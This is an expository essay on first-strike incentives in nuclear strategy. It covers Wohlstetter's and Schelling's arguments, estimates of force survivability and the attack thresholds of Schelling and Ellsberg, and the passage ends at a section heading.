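# The delicate balance of terror: when vulnerable forces give rational rivals a reason to strike first

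## What a first-strike incentive is and where the argument came from

A first-strike incentive is a reason for a state to attack a rival's forces before the rival can use them. The idea is part of nuclear strategy, the study of how states threaten, deter and fight one another with nuclear weapons, and took its present form in the United States in 1958. Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling did the most to shape it. Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, worked at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation whose main client was the US Air Force. Schelling was an economist at Yale. Both came to think that the design of nuclear forces could give a government a reason to attack, even if it would much rather have peace.

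*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) compares the worst case to a gun duel in the old West. In this case, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's society and retaliatory weapons by striking first. Waiting would be very dangerous for both, even if neither hated the other, because the side that struck first would escape unhurt and the other would have little hope of surviving.

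Schelling (1980) used the same picture in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. The revolver allowed either man to kill the other, but it did not ensure that both would die. Schelling then supposed that both men could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim. In that case, neither would gain by drawing early, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other would try. Another benefit, Schelling argued, is that a state whose weapons would survive an attack has less need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm.

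### The terms

A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy a rival's forces before the rival can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with more damage than the attacker would accept for anything the attack could win. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, credit Wohlstetter and his RAND colleagues with coining "first strike" and "second strike".

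The two duels differ in survivability, which is how much of a force, including its command, would still work after an attack. A vulnerable force has little survivability, however large it is. By Schelling's arithmetic, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Wohlstetter made the same point from the attacker's side, arguing that one outmoded atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground.

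Counterforce means attacking the other side's weapons and command rather than its cities. A weapon that can only kill people, and cannot damage the enemy's striking force, gives its owner no reason to strike first. Schelling called such a weapon "profoundly defensive", a conclusion many people find repellent at first. The incentive to strike first comes from weapons built to find and destroy missiles and bombers, because they are most effective when their targets are still on the ground. Measures against surprise attack therefore aim to protect weapons, above all the retaliatory weapons that would kill the most people.

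Writers on the subject also distinguish two motives for going first. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively when it expects the other side to become too strong later. A gunman who fires when he sees his rival reach for a holster is preempting, while one who fires today because his rival has ordered a better pistol is acting preventively. Vulnerable forces matter most for preemption, but a state that expects its own forces to become vulnerable next year also has a preventive motive.

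First-strike advantage is how much better off a side would be, if war comes, by striking first than by being struck first. This advantage can be large even when peace is better for that side than war, even if it strikes first. First-strike stability is a balance in which neither side, even in a crisis, does better by attacking than by waiting. Equal numbers of weapons do not produce this stability, just as the two men in Wohlstetter's duel may be perfectly matched and still have reason to shoot first.

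### What "rational" promises

In this literature, a rational leader chooses the action that is best by their own values, given their own beliefs. The values don't have to be humane or the beliefs correct. Wohlstetter pointed out that a government might calculate that its national interest justified all-out war, for reasons Washington would think quite inadequate. This would be a miscalculation only from the American point of view.

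Rational rivals also do not necessarily know the same things. Some military commentators in the 1950s were reassured by the uncertainty of nuclear war, reasoning that no one would gamble on such a doubtful outcome. Wohlstetter replied that they were confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. An attacker can study the defender's weak points for years and then choose when to strike. The defender's ignorance of how many missiles the attacker has, or how accurate they are, will not deter the attacker.

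Wohlstetter judged deterrence by comparing risks, and he argued that even a rational leader might strike first if striking looked less dreadful than waiting. P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate who had worked on military operations during the Second World War, found this incredible. In a 1962 reply that Zarate and Sokolski quote, he wrote that Wohlstetter had neither thought deeply about the consequences of nuclear war nor imagined himself taking the step that he seemed to think it sane for the Soviets to take. That is a fair objection to anyone who expects such an attack, but Wohlstetter's group wrote in their 1956 report that they did not think a Russian attack was imminent. The objection is weaker against the claim that a leader might strike if waiting looked worse, because the horror of nuclear war also counts against waiting when there is a serious chance that the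 other side will strike.

### The automatic balance

Most people who wrote about nuclear strategy in the late 1950s believed that two nuclear arsenals cancel each other out. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, had likened the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, a comparison that caught on. Wohlstetter listed holders of this view who agreed on little else. They included Winston Churchill and Blackett in Britain, the political writer Raymond Aron and General Pierre Gallois in France, and, in the United States, the leaders of both parties, Henry Kissinger, and the diplomat George Kennan, who thought the American concern about surprise attack was obsessive.

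Several writers drew policy conclusions from this belief. Blackett reasoned that if strategic air power had abolished global war, the West urgently needed to work out how little effort would keep it abolished. James King, a writer on limited war, suggested that the weapons of all-out war might be the easiest for both sides to give up, since neither could expect anything but disaster from using them. Gallois went further in a 1960 book that Zarate and Sokolski cite. He expected restraint to spread as more countries acquired nuclear weapons.

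The journalist Richard Rovere illustrated the common view with an extreme case. Even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, he wrote, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still appeal only to a madman. Wohlstetter observed that this example is persuasive only because the reader tacitly assumes the ten bombs will reach their targets.

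In a 1968 letter to the military historian Michael Howard, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter suggested why so many able people had made that assumption. Nearly everyone, he wrote, had thought of the atomic bomb from the beginning as a weapon for use against cities, as the Americans had used it at Hiroshima. In October 1945 Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and two fellow physicists wrote in *Life* magazine that if each side had enough bombs to wipe out the other's cities, the two were roughly equal, even if one had three times as many. Their reasoning holds if the attacker targets only cities, because the other side's bombers can still retaliate, but it fails if the attacker targets the bombers.

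### The bomber bases

Wohlstetter came to this idea through a question about airfields. According to RAND's own account, the work dates to the summer of 1951, when the Air Staff wanted advice on where to base the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear strike force. The existing plan was to fly them, in a war or crisis, from about 30 bases in the continental United States to about 70 overseas installations closer to their targets. Wohlstetter at first thought the question was routine logistics, but he changed his mind over a weekend.

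Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, measured how far each possible base lay from its targets, from good entry points into Soviet defences, from its sources of supply, and from the places where an enemy attack could start. They then worked out how these distances together affected the force's cost and its likely losses in the air and on the ground. The last distance counted heavily against the existing plan, because the Soviet Union could easily hit bases close to its territory. The team recommended keeping the bombers at home and using foreign airfields mainly for refuelling, which was also much cheaper. According to Zarate and Sokolski, the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion by late 1953.

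The team had not set out to study deterrence, but it noticed the bombers' vulnerability during its first study and made that the subject of a second. An early and admittedly tentative paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), concluded that the planned bomber defences would be entirely ineffective against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning. The full report followed in September 1956. According to Zarate and Sokolski, it described bombers that needed hours or even days to get ready and were crowded together on a few airfields without adequate shelter. The team also rejected the obvious remedy of buying more aircraft, writing that matching the Russians plane for plane was strictly irrelevant to deterrence.

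These reports were secret, but the public learned from Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, that Soviet rockets could cross continents. The United States responded by speeding up its own bomber and missile programs, including the intermediate-range Thor and Jupiter missiles, which it planned to station in Europe. Wohlstetter thought this response confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. Thor and Jupiter would be so close to Soviet territory that they were unlikely to survive an attack, yet they would be potent weapons for a surprise attack, and the Soviets might find it hard to tell whether they were meant for retaliation or a first strike. He had argued more generally in talks since 1957 that retaliation has to clear a series of obstacles, of which surviving the attack is only one, and that having the bomb does not guarantee clearing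 any of them. RAND printed the essay at the end of 1958, and the journal *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter version in January 1959.

### Schelling's paper

Some months earlier, Schelling (1958) took up a different problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. He asked whether two rational players who understand their predicament can still fall victim to the logic that governs their expectations of each other. He opened with the example of an armed householder and an armed burglar who would both prefer that the burglar leave quietly.

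According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, by the historian of science Benjamin Wilson (2019), Schelling wrote the paper in London between February and April 1958, while on leave from Yale. The British press was full of reports of crippled aircraft and stray bombs. In April the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, seized on an inaccurate news report that American bombers had set off for Russia after radar operators mistook meteorites for an attack. Schelling therefore worried about a war that neither side wanted. He drew on his training in the 1940s as a Keynesian economist, when he learned to build mathematical models in which quantities such as national income and spending adjust to one another and either reach a balance or move further and further from it. He treated each side's probability of attacking by mistake in much the same way.

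Wilson shows that Schelling and Wohlstetter borrowed from each other, though the usual account has Schelling building on Wohlstetter. Schelling's April paper contains nothing about protecting forces for retaliation, and Wilson finds no sign that he had read the RAND studies. Wohlstetter began to speak of the "stability" of the balance only in May 1958, just after Schelling's paper had circulated at RAND. Schelling arrived there in late summer, adopted the language of first and second strikes, and by December had combined the two ideas, arguing that the balance is stable when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

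Wilson concludes that strategists invented the idea of stability rather than discovering it in the logic of deterrence. The historical case is persuasive because it rests on dated drafts and pencilled changes in Wohlstetter's typescript, but it does not settle whether the combined argument is sound. The link also fit the April paper's model, which already included a value for winning by successful surprise, and vulnerable forces make that value large.

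### The claim and its rival

The claim is that when each side could destroy most of the other's ability to retaliate by striking first, both leaders may decide that attacking is less dangerous than waiting, even if they reason well and prefer peace to war.

A rival explanation is that such wars would come from misread signals, faulty equipment, frightened officers or leaders with a false picture of their enemy. Wohlstetter accepted that these things happen but treated them as a separate danger, which the remedies for rational attack could make somewhat worse because forces on higher alert have more accidents. In a 1960 essay that Wilson quotes, Schelling argued that it was better to regard accidental war as the deterrence problem itself, because an accident becomes a war when someone thinks it too risky to wait and see. The two explanations imply different remedies. Better information and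 calmer leaders should remove the danger if error is its only cause, but they would not remove it in Wohlstetter's duel, where both gunmen already see the situation exactly as it is.

To find out whether a particular balance gives either side a reason to strike first, an analyst has to estimate how much of each force would survive a surprise attack, then ask whether striking looks better than waiting. The next questions are whether each side's fear increases the other's, and how sure a leader should be of a warning before acting on it. Since both sides would lose by a war, anyone who claims that they have a reason to strike first must also explain why they don't simply settle. Past crises show whether leaders have reasoned this way, and the answers to all these questions guide the choice of remedy. The same steps can be tried on rivals whose most important weapons are not nuclear, such as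 states competing in AI or, much more speculatively, two superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task).

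## Estimating what would survive a surprise attack

Whether a balance tempts either side to attack depends on what each could still use after being attacked, and the number of weapons it owns in peacetime is a poor guide to that. Wohlstetter, replying to Richard Rovere's example of ten American bombers, generously assumed that they were at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand a nuclear explosion anywhere outside the lip of its crater. Even then, he calculated, the chance that one of them would survive the huge attack aimed at it was about one in a million, after allowing for missiles that failed or missed. A few of the ten might already be in the air, armed and ready, but they would have to fly through alerted air defences, and he expected them to do very little damage compared with what Russia had suffered in the past.

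In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) made a similar estimate for the forces that the United States planned to have in 1962. Using American intelligence's forecast of Soviet missile numbers for that year, they estimated that a surprise attack could destroy more than 97 per cent of the bombers on ground alert and more than 90 per cent of the intercontinental missiles. The forecast proved far too high, so the Soviet Union could not have made such an attack in 1962. Their comparison of bombers and missiles as targets is still useful. The United States would have almost 2,000 bombers and fewer than 200 intercontinental missiles, but the attacker would probably need more missiles to destroy the missiles than to destroy the bombers. Many bombers shared each airfield, where one explosion could destroy them together, while an attacker would have to strike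 the sheltered missiles site by site. An estimate should therefore start from the number of separate targets, which may be much smaller than the number of weapons.

### Six obstacles to retaliation

Wohlstetter lists six obstacles that a force must overcome to retaliate, roughly in the order it would meet them.

The force must first be affordable in peacetime, year after year, and operate without too many accidents or false alarms. Missiles that moved around Europe in truck convoys would be harder to hit, but they would create serious political problems for the governments whose roads they used. Other schemes cost too much, including the popular idea of protecting bombers simply by spreading them over more bases. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years. If nothing else protected the squadron,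 a single Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars might destroy all of it, a cost ratio of about thirty to one. To allow for missiles that fail or miss, he put the attacker's advantage at ten to one or better, which amounts to assuming about three missiles fired at each squadron. Even at that ratio, a defender could not expect to keep up by adding squadrons.

Next, the force must survive the attack. Bombers on the ground deep inside a radar network do well against enemy bombers because they have time to take off. They do much less well against intercontinental missiles, and badly against missiles fired from the sea. Polaris, the submarine-launched missile the US Navy was developing, had a clear advantage because its submarines could move and hide.

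Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. This step was a severe problem for both Polaris and airborne bombers on patrol, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.

The fourth obstacle is distance. Most American bombers of the period could not fly to Soviet targets and back without tankers or foreign airfields. A bomber that survived and received its orders might still be of little use if its tanker had been destroyed on the ground.

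The force has to get past interceptors and missile defences over enemy territory. The designers of Polaris and of Minuteman, a planned land-based missile, had kept both small so they would be easy to move or disperse, which left less room for decoys and radar jammers.

The last factor is the target's own shelters. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons, with an average accuracy of two miles, might kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000 people. If the inhabitants had shelters that could withstand 100 pounds per square inch of pressure, the attacker would need about 60 such weapons, and deep rock shelters might raise the number to more than a thousand.

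A choice that helps a force at one obstacle may hurt it at another. Polaris was among the best systems at the second obstacle but among the doubtful ones at the third, fifth and sixth. Losses also compound, so a force that kept 70 per cent of its remaining strength at each of the five wartime obstacles would deliver only about 17 per cent of its original strength.

### The missiles in Europe

Wohlstetter used the same reasoning to argue that Thor and Jupiter missiles, based so close to Soviet territory, would probably add little to the power to retaliate. At that range, the Soviet Union could deliver perhaps 50 to 100 times the explosive power it could send across the Atlantic with the same resources, and its missiles would be more than twice as accurate. The sites would have little or no warning and, according to press reports, no bomb-resistant shelters. The Air Force had already judged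 bases in these areas too exposed for its bombers, and Wohlstetter saw no reason to think missiles there would be less vulnerable.

The early missiles would be less ready than bombers on alert because they used liquid oxygen, which could not stay in the missile for long. Many people nevertheless assumed that missiles would escape an attack because a crew could fire them at the push of a button. Deciding to fire was also harder than deciding to launch bombers, because nobody could reliably recall a missile. A commander could send bombers towards their targets on an uncertain warning, with orders to turn back unless told to continue. Before firing missiles, he would have to wait for better evidence, and where two governments shared control, both would have to find the evidence good enough.

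Supporters of the missiles argued that an attacker could not hit bases scattered over several countries all at once. Wohlstetter replied that a missile's flight time is easy to calculate, so an attacker could time its launches to hit Okinawa, Britain, California and Ohio almost together. Supporters also argued that the missiles would give the allies their own deterrent. He answered that the missiles could not deter an attack they would not survive, no matter who owned them. His case is strong as an estimate of retaliation, but it does not count against the missiles' political purpose, which was to reassure allies who feared that the United States would no longer defend them. He accepted that this need was urgent.

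### The arithmetic

Most estimates of surviving weapons rest on a short formula. Suppose that the defender has N separate targets, that each attacking warhead has a probability p of destroying the target it is aimed at, and that the attacker sends k warheads at each target. One warhead leaves its target standing with probability 1 − p. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, all k of them leave it standing with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected number of survivors is then

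N(1 − p)^k

Rovere's example shows how strongly the exponent affects survival. With ten thousand missiles against ten bombers, each bomber faces a thousand missiles. A kill chance of about 1.5 per cent per missile would be enough to reduce a bomber's chance of survival to Wohlstetter's one in a million.

The value of p depends on the strength of the target, the power and reliability of the warhead and, above all, its accuracy. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), a study for the US Senate, gives figures for an underground silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch. If half of an attacker's warheads land within 1,200 feet of the silo, a reliable one-megaton warhead has a slightly less than even chance of destroying it. Cutting that distance to 600 feet raises the chance to almost 90 per cent. An equally accurate warhead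 with only the power of the Hiroshima bomb would have less than a 20 per cent chance. A miss of two or three miles hardly matters against a large city, so weapons that threaten cities very effectively may pose little threat to silos.

Missiles have become much more accurate since then. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief from International Security, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If two warheads were aimed at each of 200 silos, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about two at the 2017 rate.

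For a submarine or a missile on a truck, p must also include the chance that the attacker finds it. Lieber and Press point out that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. They expect better sensors and faster data processing, with help from AI, to make hiding even harder.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used the same arithmetic without writing out the formula. He supposed that a state needs about 100 surviving missiles to retaliate severely enough, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must destroy just over half, so it needs slightly more than 200. If the defender has 400, the attacker must destroy just over three quarters of them and needs more than 800. If the defender has 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. Each time the defender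 doubles its force, the attacker must send one more missile at every target, so the number it needs grows faster than the defender's force. This is why Schelling thought a limit on missile numbers might be safer if it were set high.

He added in a footnote that the figures assume the attacker fires everything at once, or at least cannot see which targets it has already destroyed. An attacker that could see which targets survived each salvo would need fewer missiles. Against 800 targets, it could fire 800 missiles, then 400 at the survivors, then 200, using 1,400 in total instead of 2,400. This would work only if the attacker had good reconnaissance and the defender did not launch its remaining missiles between salvos.

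### Two states with 200 missiles each

The effect of weapon design is easiest to see when the two sides are equal. Suppose two states each have 200 missiles in separate silos, and every warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to fire all 200 to put one warhead on each silo. It destroys 100 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 100. The Congressional Budget Office called an attack of this kind "a self-disarming act", and gave this as one reason people in the 1960s had thought missiles in silos were essentially safe.

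If each missile now carries three warheads that can go to different targets, the attacker can put two warheads on every silo with 134 missiles. This leaves the defender with 50 missiles and the attacker with 66. Neither side starts with more missiles than before, and the warheads are no more accurate, but the state that strikes first now ends up with more missiles than its rival.

| Warheads per missile | Warheads aimed at each silo | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the attacker keeps | Missiles the defender keeps |
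|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 67 | 133 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 134 | 66 | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 200 | 0 | 25 |

A missile with one warhead destroys half a missile on average, so the attacker uses more missiles than it destroys, but a missile with three warheads can destroy one and a half. This advantage shrinks as the attack gets heavier, because more warheads fall on silos already destroyed. The first 67 missiles destroy 100 silos and the next 67 destroy only 50 more.

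The attacker's lead of 66 to 50 does not make the attack a good idea, because the 50 surviving missiles would carry 150 warheads, which could destroy a great many cities if the order to fire reached them. The figures measure how much the first strike changes the balance between the two forces. Whether any leader would find the result tempting depends on what they expect to happen if they wait.

### Where the estimates go wrong

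The most common mistake is still to compare peacetime inventories or to accept an impressive number without checking it. In the late 1950s many people believed that a third of American bombers were in the air at any moment, ready for combat. Wohlstetter found in congressional testimony that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, including flights without bombs or with only part of their fuel. The columnist Joseph Alsop did try to count targets, and argued that an attacker would have to hit at least 400 bomber bases in the NATO countries alone, which he thought impossible. According to Wohlstetter, that number was more than ten times too high.

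An estimate also needs to include every part of a force. By the late 1970s many American analysts worried about the country's missiles in silos. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Soviet missiles with an accuracy of 1,200 to 1,500 feet could probably destroy no more than 40 to 60 per cent of them, and that better missiles might destroy over 90 per cent by the mid-to-late 1980s. But about half of the American warheads were on submarines, and bombers carried about half of the force's destructive power, measured by the area it could devastate. Even if an attack had destroyed every missile in the silos, the United States could still have devastated the Soviet Union. The two states in the example above have no submarines or bombers, so they are more vulnerable than the superpowers were.

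Other estimates assume that the enemy will attack in a way that suits the defender. Published studies in the 1950s often assumed that Soviet bombers would cross the Arctic in a mass, through the main American radar line, perhaps after days of visible preparation by ground troops. Wohlstetter called these "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". An enemy planning a surprise attack would look for the routes that gave the least warning, and Wohlstetter and Rowen thought it would probably hold back much of its force to avoid revealing the attack. They therefore tested American plans against whatever the Soviet Union could feasibly build or do, including new defences and the evacuation of cities, instead of against a single forecast.

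A subtler error is that the formula treats each warhead's success or failure as independent of the others. If that were true, chance variation would be small. Two warheads on each of 200 silos, with p at 0.5, would leave between 38 and 62 missiles about 95 per cent of the time. But the attacker's missiles of one type share a design and may share a fault. If the attacker thinks its true kill chance is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the average is still 0.5, but the attack will leave either about 98 missiles or about 18. Hidden forces carry the same risk for the defender, since one advance in detection could expose a whole fleet of submarines.

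The Congressional Budget Office's results show how large such shared errors may be. In its projection of an attack with very accurate missiles, about 100 of roughly 1,000 American missiles would survive, but there was a 5 per cent chance that 250 would. If each silo's survival had been independent of the others, the number would almost always have been within about 20 of 100. The study gives good reasons for the wider range. The United States tested its missiles over the Pacific, where gravity is slightly different from gravity on the route over the Arctic, and the Soviet Union presumably had a similar problem. Treaties also prevented anyone from testing a silo against a real nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

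The blast, heat and debris from one warhead may also destroy the next to arrive, an effect known as fratricide. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an attack using one type of Soviet missile, with two warheads per silo, would destroy 54 per cent of the silos if the second warhead served only as a spare in case the first failed. Trying to explode both would destroy 62 per cent if it worked, but only 44 per cent if the first explosions destroyed the second warheads. Most analysts thought that two explosions per silo was the limit. If so, an attacker cannot keep raising k, and Schelling's attack with 2,400 missiles on 800 would destroy fewer missiles than the formula suggests. With two effective warheads per silo at p = 0.5, about 200 of the 800 would survive.

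These uncertainties seem to count against Wohlstetter's view that uncertainty troubles the defender more than the attacker. He was right that long study of the target removes some of the attacker's doubts, such as where the bombers are or how many are ready. But the attacker cannot learn this way how its missiles will perform on a route they have never flown. A careful defender will therefore plan for the low end of the range, and a careful attacker for the high end. In the example with the uncertain kill chance, these are 18 and 98 surviving missiles, and both sides could be reasoning well. The attacker's estimate matters more for deterrence, but a defender who fears the low figure may act on that fear.

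### Command

The most serious omission is command, because weapons that survive are useless if nobody can order their use. Wohlstetter and Rowen wrote that after an attack, the government must learn that it has happened and who made it, the people with authority to respond must be alive and in touch, and their decision must reach the crews. They considered this harder to protect than the weapons, since a country can have many missiles but only one president. They calculated that keeping a substitute for the President in the air at all times would take about ten people, each flying 73 hours a month. Communications were also vulnerable, because telephone cables came above ground at river crossings and in city exchanges, and nuclear explosions at high altitude could black out radio.

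The formula also breaks down when command can fail, in a way the average does not show. Suppose the defender in the example expects to have 50 missiles left, but there is a one in five chance that no order will get through. The average number available falls only to 40, but the attacker faces a four in five chance of retaliation by 50 missiles and a one in five chance of none. A desperate leader might see those odds very differently from certain retaliation by 40.

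By the 1980s some specialists thought that the command system was the weakest point of both superpowers. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that fairly large numbers of individual weapons could survive a determined attack, but that 1 to 5 per cent of either side's arsenal would be enough to disable the other's command system. These percentages do not apply directly to smaller forces. One per cent of a superpower's arsenal was a hundred warheads or more, while 1 per cent of the 600 warheads in the example is only six. A small state may have fewer command centres, but six warheads might still not be enough to destroy them all.

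Steinbruner also explained why the weakness is hard to remove. In peacetime, armed forces want to prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority from the top. The more strictly they enforce this, the more an enemy gains by destroying the top command. They can prepare lower commanders to act on their own in a crisis, but then the leaders have less control over how a war might start. He concluded that a threat to command gives a government a powerful incentive to strike first if it judges that war is unavoidable, possibly even when most of its missiles would survive an attack.

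## Comparing the cost of striking with the cost of waiting

In the example of two states with 200 missiles each, a surprise attack left the victim with 50 missiles and 150 warheads when each missile carried three. No sane leader would choose to face those 150 warheads in ordinary times. But a leader who expects an attack tonight must either strike first and face 150 warheads or wait and leave the rival free to use all 600.

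"Deterrence is a matter of comparative risks," Wohlstetter wrote. He noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered very well. He thought there were plausible circumstances in which the Soviets could be confident of losing considerably fewer people in a nuclear war, if their planners chose sensibly and American planners did not. A surprise attack could then be the smaller risk if waiting risked a disastrous defeat in a war on their periphery, a revolt that spread from their satellite states into Russia, or an American attack.

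The comparison with the Second World War is doubtful, because the Soviet Union suffered those losses over four years, in a war it had not chosen. But the argument holds without it, as long as the losses from striking first are smaller than the losses from waiting, after allowing for how likely each is.

### The four outcomes

Schelling set out the choice as a table. Each side either attacks or waits, which gives four possible outcomes. Their values to one side are:

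| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | No war: 1 | Struck by surprise: −h |
| **This side attacks** | Strikes alone: h | Both strike: 0 |

On an arbitrary scale, peace is worth 1 to each side and a war in which both strike at once is worth 0. Surprise is worth h, so a side that achieves it scores h and its victim scores −h. First-strike advantage, the difference between striking first and being struck first, is therefore 2h. As long as h is below 1, both sides prefer peace to any kind of war.

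Let P be the probability that the rival will attack. The calculation treats P as given, although it depends partly on how much the rival fears an attack itself. A side that waits gets peace with probability 1 − P and a surprise attack with probability P, so waiting is worth

(1 − P) − Ph

on average. A side that attacks gets h if the rival was going to wait and 0 if the rival was also attacking, so attacking is worth

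(1 − P)h

on average. Multiplying this out gives h − Ph. The term −Ph appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so waiting is better when 1 − P is greater than h, or

P < 1 − h

The attack threshold is therefore 1 − h.

The same result follows from comparing two possible mistakes. A side that attacks a rival who would have waited gives up peace for a one-sided war, at a cost of 1 − h. A side that waits for a rival who then attacks suffers a surprise attack when it could at least have struck at the same time, at a cost of h. Schelling gave the general rule in a footnote. Whatever the values, and even if they differ between the two sides, waiting is better when

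P/(1 − P) < cost of attacking needlessly / cost of failing to attack

The left side is the odds that the rival will attack. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a leader should wait unless an attack is more likely than not.

The next table shows this calculation for three values of h and compares the two choices for a leader who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of attack.

| h | Attack threshold | Value of waiting if P is 20% | Value of attacking if P is 20% |
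|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.72 |

When h is 0.9, the leader does better by attacking, despite preferring peace and believing that the rival will probably leave the country alone.

The value of P depends on the period it covers. A leader who puts the risk of attack at 2 per cent a month faces a risk of about 70 per cent over five years. That is above the threshold for h = 0.5, though the risk in any single month is far below it. The monthly figure is the right one if the leader can decide again next month on terms no worse than today's. If the country's forces will be more vulnerable by then, waiting is worse than the table shows.

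### How vulnerability lowers the threshold

Schelling could use one number for both the gain and the loss because his two sides were identical. When the sides differ, the gain from striking alone depends on how vulnerable the rival's force is, and the loss from being struck depends on how vulnerable one's own force is. Below, the gain or loss is 0.1 when the force under attack is secure and 0.9 when it is vulnerable. These values are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable way to convert a number of surviving missiles into a value for h.

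| Rival's force | Own force | Striking alone | Being struck | Attack threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Secure | 0.1 | −0.1 | 90% |
| Vulnerable | Secure | 0.9 | −0.1 | 50% |
| Secure | Vulnerable | 0.1 | −0.9 | 50% |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | 0.9 | −0.9 | 10% |

The two middle rows show the same situation from each side, with one state's missiles exposed and the other's safe. Both thresholds fall from 90 to 50 per cent. The safe state is tempted to strike because its attack would nearly succeed, and the exposed state is tempted because it has so much to lose by waiting. A government that leaves its weapons unprotected therefore gives both itself and its rival more reason to attack.

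The exposed state's threshold also depends on how much better it would do if both sides struck than if it were caught waiting. In the table, this difference is large. But if the rival's missiles are safe, attacking them destroys very little, and the exposed state may suffer almost as much as if it had waited. If the value of both striking is −0.8 instead of 0, the exposed state's threshold rises back to 90 per cent. Vulnerable weapons give their owner a reason to strike first only if striking would destroy missiles aimed at the country or let it use its own weapons before it loses them.

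A threshold can also fall without any change in weapons. Wohlstetter's examples of defeat and revolt lower it by making avoiding nuclear war less attractive. Suppose h = 0.5 and a losing war abroad cuts the value of waiting in peace from 1 to 0.6. The loss from attacking needlessly then drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the threshold falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. The leader could also back down in the dispute, an option that the four outcomes leave out.

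### Ellsberg's critical risk

Analysts can use a similar calculation to judge a proposed weapon before anyone builds it. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, presented one in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and described it as partly an attempt to formalise Wohlstetter's argument. Each side assigns a utility to each of three outcomes: no all-out war, striking first and striking second. Utilities are numbers chosen so that the gamble a leader prefers always has the highest average utility. Each side also estimates how likely the other is to strike within a certain period, which is its subjective probability of an attack.

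A side that strikes gets the strike-first outcome, whatever its rival had planned. A side that waits gets either no war or the strike-second outcome. Ellsberg called the probability of attack at which the two choices are equally good the critical risk:

critical risk = (no war − strike first) / (no war − strike second)

Suppose a leader cares only about deaths at home, and expects 10 million after striking first and 60 million after being struck. The critical risk is 10/60, or about 17 per cent. If more of the enemy's weapons would survive, so that striking first would still lead to 50 million deaths, the critical risk rises to about 83 per cent.

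Ellsberg's critical risk is an attack threshold, but it is lower than Schelling's for the same values. When h is 0.5, it is one third instead of one half. It is lower because Ellsberg's attacker always strikes first, while Schelling allowed for both sides striking at once, in which case neither gains from surprise. Ellsberg's threshold suits a leader who expects an attack next week, while Schelling's suits one who thinks the enemy's missiles may already be on their way.

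Ellsberg's example was the plan to put unprotected missiles in Europe. Like Wohlstetter, he thought they would add little to the American ability to retaliate. They would mainly make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union and much better for the United States. He gave no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the consequences.

| | Soviet Union, before | Soviet Union, after | United States, before | United States, after |
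|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Strike first | 40 | 38 | 40 | 70 |
| Strike second | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical risk | 60% | 31% | 60% | 30% |

With these figures, the missiles make a Soviet attack slightly less attractive in itself, but half as much risk of an American attack would now be enough to justify one. The missiles also halve the American critical risk, which would give Soviet leaders more reason to expect an attack.

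Ellsberg wanted high critical risks and a wide gap between the expected utility of waiting and that of striking. A narrow gap might disappear if the estimates were wrong or circumstances changed. Even a correct estimate would not rule out an impulsive decision or an unauthorized attack by subordinates.

### When fear makes the difference

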